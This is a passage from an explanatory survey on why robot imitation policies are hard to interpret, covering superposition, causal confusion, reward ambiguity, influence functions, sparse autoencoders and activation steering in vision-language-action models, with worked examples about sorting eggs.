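One explanation for this mixing is that networks represent more things than they can keep separate. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how this could work. They use *feature* to mean a property of the input that a network represents. They assume that each feature has its own direction, a list of numbers that the network adds to its activations when the feature is present. With two activations, or dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap.

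Suppose a network has two activations for three features that are equally important and equally rare. The best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with 120 degrees between any two directions:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| The egg is brown | (1, 0) |
| The egg is cracked | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| The lid is open | (−0.5, −0.87) |

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and adds the results. If only "brown" is present, the activations are (1, 0). The reading for "brown" is 1, but the readings for "cracked" and "open" are both −0.5. Elhage and colleagues call these false readings *interference*. The network can remove them with a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, which leaves the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0.

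The method fails when features are present together. For a brown, cracked egg under a closed lid, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and "brown" and "cracked" both read 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0), as if none were. These failures are uncommon when features are rare. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are present together in about 0.7% of situations.

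An engineer who watched the first activation would see −0.5 for both a cracked egg and an open lid. The activation has no single meaning for the engineer to find, however long they watch.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress made-up features into fewer numbers and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features if all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never kept more features than they had dimensions, because interference between features would have added more error than keeping the extra features removed.

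The researchers warn that it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks. But real networks would certainly benefit from superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that the image classifier ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 categories from 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096. None of this work studied robots, but vision-language-action models contain language models of the same general kind, so they probably use superposition too.

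Recovering the features is much harder in a trained network than in the triangle. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the features are usually unknown, so researchers must estimate them with tools such as sparse autoencoders. An activation that responds to several unrelated features doesn't prove superposition, because a network with enough room could keep its features at right angles but have them point between the activations instead of along them.

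Superposition also weakens two tests that earlier sections relied on, linear probes and editing activations. If a network stores two rare features in a single dimension, according to Shi and colleagues, a decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while any linear decoder leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained. A linear probe can therefore recover a feature poorly even when the network itself recovers it well. Editing activations is a weaker test because, as *Spectral Superposition* (2026) observes, changing one feature inevitably disturbs others. Suppose a researcher adds (1, 0) to the activations for a cracked white egg, to see what the robot does when it registers the egg as brown. The reading for "cracked" falls from 1 to 0.5. If the robot now packs an egg that it would have thrown away, the cause may be the lower "cracked" reading and not the colour.

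### The driver and the brake light

Labelling every part of a network would not fully solve the problem, because demonstrations record what a person did but not why. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. This fits the recordings but mistakes an effect of braking for its cause. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered learns to brake for pedestrians instead.

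The wrong rule can fit the recorded driving well. In a made-up example, a ten-minute recording has 20 frames a second, the driver brakes ten times, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on the first frame of each braking and on the first frame after it. It makes 20 errors in 12,000 frames, so it is right 99.8% of the time. On the road, though, the car sets off with the light off, so the policy doesn't brake. The light then stays off, and the policy never brakes.

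To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of policies on the same demonstrations of five simple control tasks and video games. One policy in each pair also received the demonstrator's previous action, which in the video games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both policies predicted actions in unseen demonstrations almost perfectly. But the policies with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had a lower error on unseen demonstrations but scored worse when it played.

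This pattern is a useful warning sign because more information should make a task easier. It also appears in a driving experiment that the paper reproduces from another team. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out recordings better than one that didn't (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it drove only 54% as far. It also had nearly twice as many collisions, although that figure varied a lot. The most likely explanation is that the policy was copying its own past actions, but the experiment doesn't show this directly.

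*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats copying the previous action as a distinct and widespread problem. A robot that records 50 steps a second usually does almost the same thing in one step as in the last, so repeating the previous action predicts the next one very well but is a poor way to do a task such as packing eggs.

Current robots have similar trouble with their surroundings. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) lists camera viewpoint, background and lighting among the incidental cues that policies come to rely on. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) states what a policy without such shortcuts would satisfy:

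P(a | u, v) = P(a | u),

where u is what ought to determine the action a, such as an object's shape and position, and v is a cue that merely accompanies it, such as the texture of the background. Changing v alone should then make no difference to what the robot does.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) argues that extra data reduces the problem only if it adds the relevant variation. If every brown egg in the demonstrations is large and every white one is small, a policy that sorts by size has the same loss as one that sorts by colour. Another thousand hours of the same eggs would not change that, but adding a few small brown eggs would give the two policies different losses.

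### Finding the cause by intervening

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to try out different guesses about which inputs matter:

1. Train a single network on the demonstrations while hiding a random selection of its inputs each time, and tell it which ones are hidden. It learns a policy for every possible selection.
2. Run the policy for one selection and record its total reward.
3. Use the results so far to estimate how much each input helps or hurts, and favour selections that look promising.
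4. Repeat, and keep the best selection.

The third step is necessary because the number of selections grows so fast. In Pong, the researchers compressed each image into 30 numbers, which gives 2³⁰, or about a billion, ways to choose among them. Instead of running the policies, researchers can ask an expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most.

In the two simplest control tasks, running the policies identified the right inputs after tens of attempts. In Pong and one other game, running them restored the performance lost when the extra number was added to the screen. Asking an expert took far fewer questions than DAgger in the control tasks but was ineffective in the games.

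The method assumes that each input stands for one thing. It performed worse when de Haan and colleagues mixed one task's inputs with a fixed rotation. If every number blends the brake light and the pedestrian, hiding one number removes some of both. Superposition produces this blending inside a network, so the first obstacle makes the second harder to remove. The researchers also tested the method only in simple settings where they had planted the misleading cue themselves.

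Later work needs less access to the expert. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary only the task's starting situation. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert. But they too start from inputs that are already separate, and they tested the method on two simple control systems.

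### Many goals fit the same movements

People often explain an action by its goal. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the goal of a robot or its demonstrator from examples of behaviour, by looking for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour the best choice. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives some simple reasons why more than one reward function fits the same behaviour. If every action earns the same reward, all behaviour is equally good, including the observed behaviour. Doubling all the rewards also doesn't change which behaviour is best.

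Some of the alternatives are less trivial. The rewards below count for 10% less with each step of delay, so the discount factor γ is 0.9:

| What the robot does | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts an egg from the bowl | 0 | 0.45 |
| Keeps holding it | 0 | −0.05 |
| Puts it back in the bowl | 0 | −0.5 |
| Places it in the carton | 1 | 0.5 |

Lifting an egg and placing it earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under reward A and 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 under reward B. Lifting it and putting it back earns nothing under either. The two rewards always favour the same behaviour, so no number of recordings can distinguish them, even though someone who read reward B might conclude that lifting eggs is part of the goal.

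Reward B comes from a general method called potential shaping. The method assigns any number Φ to each state, with zero for states that end the task, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward. Here Φ is 0.5 while the robot holds an egg and 0 otherwise. Over a whole task the additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which rewards remain possible even with unlimited data of several kinds. Recordings of the best possible behaviour leave especially many, because they reveal very little about rewards in situations the demonstrator never enters. A person who never breaks an egg shows that breaking one isn't better than packing it, but not how much worse it is.

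This is harmless if the only aim is to reproduce the behaviour in the same conditions, because all the remaining rewards lead to it, but it matters when conditions change. Suppose a firm grip breaks one egg in ten. One reward gives this grip 1 for a whole egg and 0 for a broken one, which averages 0.9. Another gives it 0.9 whether or not the egg breaks. If a slow, gentle grip is worth 0.7 under both rewards, both favour the firm grip. Now suppose the eggs have thinner shells and the firm grip breaks half of them. Its average falls to 0.5 under the first reward, so the gentle grip becomes the better choice. Under the second it is still 0.9, so a robot that maximises that reward keeps using the firm grip and breaks half the eggs.

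Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's effects change, a reward learned under the old conditions can assign the action practically any value under the new ones. The proof assumes that the reward depends on the action's outcome, as it does here.

An algorithm can still return a single reward, but only by adding a criterion that the demonstrations don't supply. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for example, proposes choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Watching the same demonstrator in different environments is better because it adds evidence. Thin-shelled eggs, for instance, would soon distinguish the two rewards above. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* also offers a solution for demonstrators whose behaviour includes a certain kind of randomness.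 A cloned policy, however, may have no goal to find, because behaviour cloning trains it only to match movements.

### From an action back to the training data

If an engineer can't find the reason in the network or the behaviour, they can ask which demonstrations produced the behaviour. Kareer and colleagues answered this for egg sorting by training with and without the human video. Repeating that for each of 10,000 demonstrations would take 10,000 training runs. An *influence function* estimates each demonstration's effect from a single run.

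Let L(θ) be the average of the losses ℓ(z, θ) over n training examples z, and let θ₀ be the weights that minimise it. At θ₀ the gradient ∇L, which lists the slope of the loss for each weight, is zero. The derivation then takes four steps:

1. Give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + εℓ(z, θ). The minimum moves to θ₀ + Δ.
2. The total slope is zero there too: ∇L(θ₀ + Δ) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ₀ + Δ) = 0.
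3. When Δ is small, the first term is about HΔ. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that measures how quickly the slopes of L change. The second term is about ε∇ℓ(z, θ₀). So Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ₀).
4. The loss on a test case changes by about ∇L(test)ᵀΔ. Dividing by ε gives

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train).

A positive value means extra weight on the training example increases the test loss. Leaving the example out corresponds to ε = −1/n.

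In a simple example, a policy has a single weight θ, which is how many millimetres the gripper squeezes any egg. Nine demonstrators squeeze by 2 mm and one by 7 mm. Training with a loss of half the squared error gives the average, θ₀ = 2.5, and H is 1. The test case is a thin-shelled egg that needs a squeeze of 1 mm.

- The test gradient is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5.
- The gradient for the 7 mm demonstration is 2.5 − 7 = −4.5.
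- The influence is −1.5 × 1 × (−4.5) = 6.75.

Removing that demonstration should therefore change the test loss by −6.75/10 = −0.675. Retraining without it gives θ = 2, and the loss falls from 1.125 to 0.5, a change of −0.625. The estimate is about 8% too large, but it correctly identifies the heavy-handed demonstrator.

### Where the estimate breaks down

The derivation assumes a smooth loss, weights at a minimum, an invertible Hessian, and a small change. Deep networks can fall short of all these conditions. Engineers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the slopes aren't zero to begin with. A network with billions of weights can also change in many ways that hardly affect its training loss, and in those directions H is close to zero. If H were 0.01 instead of 1 in the example, the formula would predict that removing one demonstration shifts the squeeze by 45 mm instead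 of 0.45 mm.

H is also far too large to compute, since for π0 it would have about 10¹⁹ entries. Practical methods approximate it instead. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which uses influence functions to choose robot demonstrations, rescales the gradients to make the estimates more stable.

Even accurate scores for individual examples can mislead about a group of them. Suppose only two demonstrations show how to pick up an egg that has rolled away, and they are nearly identical. Removing either one changes little, so both get low scores, but removing both could make the robot lose the whole skill. Actually retraining the robot without the examples, which the formula approximates, also gives uncertain results, because a retrained policy's behaviour can depend on its random starting weights, as it did with the four AlphaZero networks.

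### Which demonstrations make a robot fail

For robots there is a further difficulty, which is that nobody has the correct action for each moment of a test run. People can only see whether the robot finished the task. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, therefore estimate each demonstration's influence on success. They run the policy several times and give each run a result R of +1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action the robot took, an influence function estimates how much extra weight on a demonstration would have raised the log-probability of that action. A demonstration's score is the average over all runs of

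(R/T) × (sum of its influences on the actions in the run),

where T is the number of steps. Suppose a demonstration's influences add up to 20 in a failed run of 100 steps and to 5 in a successful one. Its score is the average of −0.2 and +0.05, which is −0.075. The demonstration mainly encouraged the actions in the failed run, so it is a candidate for removal.

One experiment resembles the brake light example. A robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if something did. The demonstrations contained both movements equally often, but the horizontal one mostly appeared with a white background. When tested against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and that book fell. It succeeded in 44% of 25 runs. A new policy trained on the demonstrations CUPID had chosen to keep succeeded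 in 84% of 25 runs, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A rival method, which compares the situations seen in successful and failed runs, seems to have attributed the failures to the stacked book instead of the background.

In another experiment, the robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf, and two thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid there. When the researchers secretly shifted the weight inside the bin, sliding stopped working and the robot failed every time. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations. Policies trained on the demonstrations it selected lifted the bin more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs. The demonstrations CUPID selected for small policies also improved π0 when the researchers trained it further on them.

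These retraining tests are good evidence that the method finds groups of demonstrations that matter, but they don't check the score of any single demonstration. How far we can narrow down responsibility also depends on the task. In one simulated task, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance. In another, removing almost any of them made the robot worse, so no short list of demonstrations could explain its success.

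CUPID identifies influential recordings but does not explain why they matter. In the bookshelf experiment it favoured removing recordings of horizontal pulls in front of white, but a person still had to notice what those recordings had in common. The researchers knew the pattern because they had set it up. Agia and colleagues leave interpreting influential demonstrations to future work. They also say that scoring a full dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy, and they used at most 300 demonstrations per task.

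*ATHENA* (2026) adapts the approach to a larger model, π0, and *TUCO* (2026) uses influence functions to choose simulated demonstrations for training real-world robots. Both are mainly ways of improving a dataset. An engineer could use the same scores for individual actions to explain one movement, but for a policy trained on thousands of hours of data, the result might be a very long list of very small numbers.

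### What video and other agents add

Superposition and the weaknesses of influence functions can affect any deep network, whatever it trained on. People also face the problem of ambiguous goals when they infer someone's aims from their actions. Causal confusion is more specific to imitation, and it does the most damage when a system's own actions change what it observes next, as the driver's braking changes the dashboard.

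Some of the remedies don't work when a robot learns from video. An expert beside the robot can say what to do with a small brown egg, but nobody can ask the person in an internet clip, or move that person to another kitchen to narrow down what they were trying to do. Video also leaves out what the hand feels. If a person sets an egg aside because it is too light, a policy trained on the video can only connect the movement with something visible.

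Cameras worn by the demonstrator may also introduce a misleading cue. People tend to look at an object before they reach for it, so the camera turns towards the object before the hand moves. A policy could learn to reach for whatever the camera has just turned towards, but a robot with a fixed camera would never get that cue. Researchers could test for this by cropping the frames to remove the turn and checking whether the predicted movements change.

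Inferred action labels can also be wrong. An influence function treats a clip and its label as a single example, so it might help an engineer find the clip labelled "3 cm left", but it couldn't show whether the hand moved left or the software failed to correct for a leaning camera.

When the demonstrator is another network, the engineer has to look beyond the student's training data. If the student picked up a preference for wolves through subliminal learning, the influential examples would be lists of numbers with no visible connection to wolves. To explain those, the engineer would have to repeat the analysis on the teacher, whose training data may belong to another company. In self-play, the derivation no longer applies because it assumes a fixed set of examples. Removing one early game would slightly change what the network learned, which could change every game it played afterwards.

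## What has been found inside robot policies?

Superposition mixes many features into each activation, but researchers can try to separate them, usually with a *sparse autoencoder*. This learns a long list of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few of those directions. Sparse autoencoders became popular in research on language models, and several groups have since applied them to vision-language-action models.

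### Separating the mixture

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on five robot policies. For a list of activations h, each one computes

z = TopK(W(h − b)), ĥ = Wᵀz + b.

Each row of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a learned offset. Multiplying by W gives a reading for every feature. TopK keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero. The second formula rebuilds the activations from those k readings. Training adjusts W and b to make ‖h − ĥ‖² small, with an extra term that brings unused features back into use. In the action expert of π0.5, h has 1,024 numbers. The larger autoencoders for this h have 8,192 features, of which at most 64 can be active at once.

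Suppose an autoencoder with k = 1 has learned the directions of the three egg features that share two activations. A cracked white egg under a closed lid gives the activations (−0.5, 0.87). The readings are −0.5 for "brown", 1 for "cracked" and −0.5 for "open", so TopK keeps only the largest, "cracked".

Unlike a linear probe, an autoencoder needs no labels. A person interprets a feature afterwards by looking at the moments when it is active and trying to work out what they have in common. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, did this for π0.5 and for OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion weights. Some features responded to grasping or carrying across many tasks, but the large majority corresponded to memorised sequences from particular demonstrations.

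Swann and colleagues sorted thousands of features by labelling a random sample by hand and training a classifier on simple statistics, such as the share of episodes in which a feature becomes active and how long it stays active. A feature that is briefly active at each grasp in 40 of 100 episodes is probably general, while one that is active through most of two episodes and inactive in the other 98 is probably specific to those two recordings. Fine-tuning on small robot datasets produced more memorisation, while DROID, a larger and more varied dataset, produced more general features. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same statistics to compare vision-language-action models with world-action models, and its comparison includes the activations for imagined future images.

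Even a general feature may not have a clear meaning. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns against assuming that the features are perfectly separated. Its method starts from events in the robot's recorded behaviour and looks for features that match them.

### An accurate autoencoder that stops the robot

π0.5 computes 50 actions at a time and has separate activations for each. Grant and colleagues trained one set of autoencoders on these separate activations and another on their average over the 50 actions. They then ran the robot with the rebuilt activations in place of the originals. The averaged autoencoders reproduced over 95% of the variance, yet success on four groups of simulated tasks fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. With the separate version it was 81.3%.

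A small error can remove the information the robot needs. Suppose the activations have a variance of 96 between chunks of actions and 4 between the actions within a chunk. Averaging over each chunk preserves 96% of the total variance, but the missing 4% contains every difference between the first action and the fiftieth, including when to close the gripper. The reported score may have been even less informative, because these autoencoders were trained to reconstruct averages. If the score was also computed on averages, it would not reflect the loss at all.

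The damage from averaging depends on the model's architecture. In OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements, averaging cut success from 80% to 7%. The small model SmolVLA succeeded about 67% of the time with or without averaging, and X-VLA succeeded more often with it (80%) than without it (51%). The damage also depends on how researchers return the result to the network. If they add only their edit to the original activations, the network keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. In one test on OpenVLA-OFT, this method raised success with averaging from 0% to 73%. Grant and colleagues did not try this method with averaging on π0.5.

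Only running the robot revealed that the averaged autoencoder's features could not explain when π0.5 closes its gripper. Someone who judged the autoencoder by its score would have gone on to interpret those features.

### Why researchers change the activations

A feature that switches on at every grasp may accompany the grasp without causing it, and the same is true of information that a probe detects. Grant and colleagues used probes on the late layers to tell which kind of instruction a policy had received, with over 99% accuracy. But when they instructed π0.5 *not* to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 attempts. The network evidently carried information about the instruction that did not affect the movement as a person would expect.

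An intervention changes the activations and leaves everything else alone, so a difference in the movement must come from the change. To *steer* with an autoencoder, researchers alter one reading in z, which gives z′, and add the difference to the network:

h′ = h + Wᵀ(z′ − z).

Setting a feature's reading to zero removes the feature, and multiplying the reading by 3 strengthens it. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes another version, in which researchers hold the feature at a large value while the model runs. A random change of the same size is the natural control, since a large enough disturbance to any part of a network may make a robot fail.

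When removing a feature has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because other features may carry the same information. In Grant and colleagues' tests, removing a single feature made no difference in 54% of concept-task combinations for π0.5, 28% for SmolVLA and 92% for OpenVLA-OFT. A readable feature may also be hard to steer. *DiMaS* (Khayatan, 2026) reports that simple linear models can read behavioural features from the part of a policy that produces movement, but simple linear changes to those features do not steer it well.

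### Faster, higher and a different object

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered robots without an autoencoder, because training one takes a lot of data. They worked with the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ.

The weight fᵢ(x), the activation of neuron i, depends on the input, while the vector wᵢ is fixed. Multiplying wᵢ by the model's output vocabulary shows which words that neuron makes more probable. Some neurons raised the probability of words about speed or height, even though the policy's training rewarded only robot actions. These meanings remained from earlier training on images and text.

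Häon and colleagues chose 10 or 20 neurons with a common theme and held their activations at a fixed value while OpenVLA carried out ten simulated tasks. Fixing the "fast" neurons made the gripper move 27.7% further on average than fixing the "slow" ones. "Up" neurons had little effect in early layers and much more in late ones. The researchers also report controlling a real arm, using a relative of π0 and training data in which the arm carried toys at different speeds and heights. Because the simulated comparison is between "fast" and "slow" neurons, it shows that the theme matters but not how much either group changes the robot's usual speed.

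Later studies steer more than speed and height. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, combine linear probes with the smallest change that gives a desired reading. If a probe computes w · h and the target is c, that change is

δ = (c − w · h) w / ‖w‖².

For w = (3, 4) and h = (1, 0), the reading is 3. To raise it to 8, the method adds 5 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.6, 0.8) to h. Grant and colleagues report in their review of the field that this approach changed how a real robot running π0.5 grasped and which object it chose. They also report that Swann and colleagues could steer a real robot's choice of object with single autoencoder features when the instruction was empty.

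In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao and colleagues use a few successful and failed runs to find activation patterns that distinguish the two, then steer the policy towards success. This raised success rates in three models. The method is useful for improving a robot but explains less than the other methods, because it makes the policy's activations more like those in successful runs without identifying what went wrong in the failed ones.

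All these experiments show that a direction *can* change the robot's movement. Even if strengthening the "fast" direction speeds up the arm, that direction may not have caused the arm to knock over a carton yesterday. To find out, an engineer would have to rerun yesterday's situation with that direction weakened.

### Replaying task A in front of scene B

Grant and colleagues wanted to know whether a policy aims for an object or for the place where that object stood in training. Steering one feature can't distinguish the two if the object was always in the same place. They therefore replaced whole layers of activations at once:

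1. Let the policy complete task A and record its activations at every step.
2. Put it in front of scene B with a different task.
3. At each step t, in the chosen layers ℓ, overwrite the activations for B with those recorded for A: H_t^{B,(ℓ)} ← H_t^{A,(ℓ)}.
4. Compare the resulting movement with the normal movements for A and for B.

This method is the activation injection that Jenner and colleagues used on a chess network, extended from a single chess position to a whole robot episode. The full study covers more than 420,000 episodes, nearly all in simulation, with five vision-language-action models and ACT, a small policy that takes no instructions. Injection had no effect at the place where the researchers applied it in ACT, so ACT is not a useful comparison for this test.

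To decide which task the robot was following, they used the cosine between two actions, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For an injected action a and the normal actions a_A and a_B,

Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B).

If the cosines are 0.9 and 0.4, Δ is 0.5 and the action counts as A's. If they are 0.62 and 0.60, Δ is 0.02, and the main results leave the case out as a near-tie (any Δ between −0.05 and 0.05). The *override rate* is the share of the remaining cases in which the action counts as A's.

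Leaving out ties can change the result a lot. Suppose 60 of 100 steps are ties, and 39 of the other 40 favour A. The override rate without ties is 97.5%. If 10 of the ties lean slightly towards A, the rate over all 100 steps is 49%.

| Policy | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | Not reported for this measure |
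| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

The π0.5 result covers 1,968 episodes and changes little with how ties are treated. Random activations of the same size gave an override rate of 45.5% in 200 episodes, about what chance would produce. The effect therefore depends on the content of A's activations, not merely on the disturbance.

The lower rates for the other models are less clear evidence about architecture. SmolVLA's 52.1% combines injections into the part that produces movement (78.6%) with injections into the part that processes images and text (25.6%), whereas the figure for π0.5 comes from the movement part alone. In SmolVLA, the researchers could also overwrite only part of each layer's output. GR00T N1.5's rate ranged from 85.6% on one group of tasks to 33.3% on another, and a measure based on the gripper's velocity, with ties included, gave only 6.7%.

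A high override rate also doesn't mean that the robot copied A's movement closely. In a follow-up with π0.5, all 35 fully injected episodes counted as A's, but their average cosine similarity was 0.55 to A's movement and 0.15 to B's. In another test, playing A's recorded activations in a shuffled order still gave an override rate of 87%. The measure seems to reflect the general direction of movement more than the order of the steps.

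### Fifty trips to the old position

The researchers repeated the test on a real arm, with a version of π0.5 trained on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. When the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl and the injected activations came from stacking blocks, the arm went for the blocks in 26 of 26 trials. When the two tasks were swapped, it completed the toy task in 18 of 26 trials, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but failed to grip it. Without injection, the arm never switched tasks in either direction.

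Grant and colleagues then moved the object for the injected task 10 to 15 cm from where it had stood during recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position, closed its gripper there and released. If another block was there, the arm picked that up instead. They conclude that the policy has learned "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to positions in the workspace rather than to the objects in view. They suggest that this explains why such policies fail when someone moves an object a few centimetres.

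The 50 trials are weaker evidence for this than they appear. The action expert in π0.5 has 18 layers, and the researchers overwrote the last two. Only the final output step comes after those layers, so the current camera images had no remaining way to affect the movement. An appendix to the paper gives the result as

x = a_A + (ε_B − ε_A),

where a_A is the action recorded for A and each ε is the set of random numbers from which flow matching starts. On the real arm, the researchers reused A's random numbers, so the difference was zero and the arm should have received exactly A's recorded commands. A tape of those commands, played back without any neural network, would also have sent the gripper to the old position.

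The experiment establishes that the last two layers contain a finished movement. It can't show whether π0.5 worked out that movement from the object's visible position or from a memorised one. Without injection, the same policy, given the instruction for A, reached for the object in its new position, so it was using its cameras to find the object during normal operation.

A test at half strength avoids part of this problem. When the researchers mixed A's activations equally with the live ones from the scene in front of the robot, 34 of 35 episodes followed A. At a quarter strength, only 4 did. But the injected activations were unusual, which limits what the test can show about ordinary use. With full injection, only 0.4% of them in one of the two layers and 6.5% in the other fell within the range that covered 95% of normal activations for other tasks.

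Runs without injection give better evidence that the policy depends on position. On one task, π0.5 failed from all 25 starting layouts in one series but succeeded from 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring series. Success rates also drop sharply in benchmarks that move objects slightly. Taken with the moved object that the arm did find, these results suggest that the policy can sometimes adjust to a new position but relies heavily on familiar layouts. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the positions might be relative to the scene instead of fixed in the room. They could have tested this by shifting the whole simulated scene, but did not.

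### How much the instruction matters

Some scenes leave little doubt about the task. In one group of simulated tasks, each scene has its own object to pick up. In another, the same scene allows ten different goals. Grant and colleagues removed the instruction and measured success:

| Policy | Own object: with instruction | Own object: without | Ten goals: with instruction | Ten goals: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
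| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0% |

All four policies relied more on the instruction when the scene was ambiguous, but SmolVLA's results didn't fit a simple rule. Without an instruction, it never succeeded on the tasks that each had their own object, yet on easy tasks from another benchmark its success rate fell only from 85% to 82%.

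The researchers also located part of the mechanism that selects the goal. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler, π0.5 completed the intended task in 12 of 150 episodes. They then added a single direction to the activations in an early layer of the part of the model that processes images and text, and successes rose to 113, compared with 139 for the real instruction. A random direction of the same size produced 6 successes, and a direction taken from another task produced 2.

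This is better evidence about normal operation than the replay, because every later layer still had to compute the movement from the current scene. However, the researchers derived the direction from runs with the real instruction in the same scene, so it restored a goal the policy could already carry out there. Similar edits worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 but not on OpenVLA-OFT. The signal also took a different form in SmolVLA, which needed a separate change for each word position. A single averaged direction failed in all 150 attempts.

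Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined the part that produces movement more closely in π0.5 and in GR00T N1.7, a later version of GR00T. They changed instructions in five ways: using a synonym, using a more general word, reversing a direction such as "left", naming an object that wasn't there, and deleting the text. For 10,000 moments from robot demonstrations, they restored the original activations one layer at a time and measured

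effect(ℓ) = M(activations restored in layer ℓ) − M(changed instruction),

where M is the error in the predicted movement. The effect is large if information in that layer changes the movement.

π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 both reacted strongly to reversed directions and missing instructions, and comparatively little to more general words or absent objects. This fits a result from Grant and colleagues, who changed the object's name in the instruction and found no significant change in where π0.5's gripper ended up. π0.5 was somewhat more sensitive to changes in verbs, and GR00T N1.7 to changes in nouns. In GR00T N1.7, the effects were concentrated in early layers and followed the regular spacing of the layers that bring in image and text information. In π0.5, they appeared in the earliest layers and some later ones. Wulff and Cangelosi treat the link between these patterns and the models' architectures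 as a hypothesis, since the models differ in other ways.

Restoring every layer separately takes a lot of computation, so the researchers first estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how the error responds to very small changes. They then checked selected layers by restoring the activations. For GR00T N1.7, the estimates agreed closely with the real effects (correlation 0.946). For π0.5, the correlation was practically zero (0.089), and for reversed directions the estimates had the wrong sign. The detailed layer pattern for π0.5 is therefore less certain, although the checks still pointed to early layers.

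The researchers tested the policy's predictions without moving a robot. They compared each prediction with the original demonstration, even when they had changed "left" to "right" in the instruction and the original movement was no longer correct. Their results show where words affect the movement, but not whether the policy responded correctly to "right" or was merely disrupted by it, because both could produce the same error.

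### Policies that learned from human video

Grant and colleagues fine-tuned their policies on robot demonstrations or used versions that others had fine-tuned, and they do not say whether any model had trained on human video earlier. None of these experiments compares a policy that learned from human video with one that did not, so it is still unknown whether a network represents a skill copied from people differently from one copied from a robot.

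The two egg-sorting policies that Kareer and colleagues trained would be good to study, because only one learned from human video. Researchers could train autoencoders on both and search for a feature that distinguishes brown eggs from white ones. If removing that feature from the policy trained with human video lowered its sorting accuracy from 78% to about 57%, while removing random features of the same size did not, that would connect a skill learned from people to a particular part of the network. Researchers would still need to test small brown eggs to check that the feature represented colour rather than size.

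## Can the system explain its own decision?

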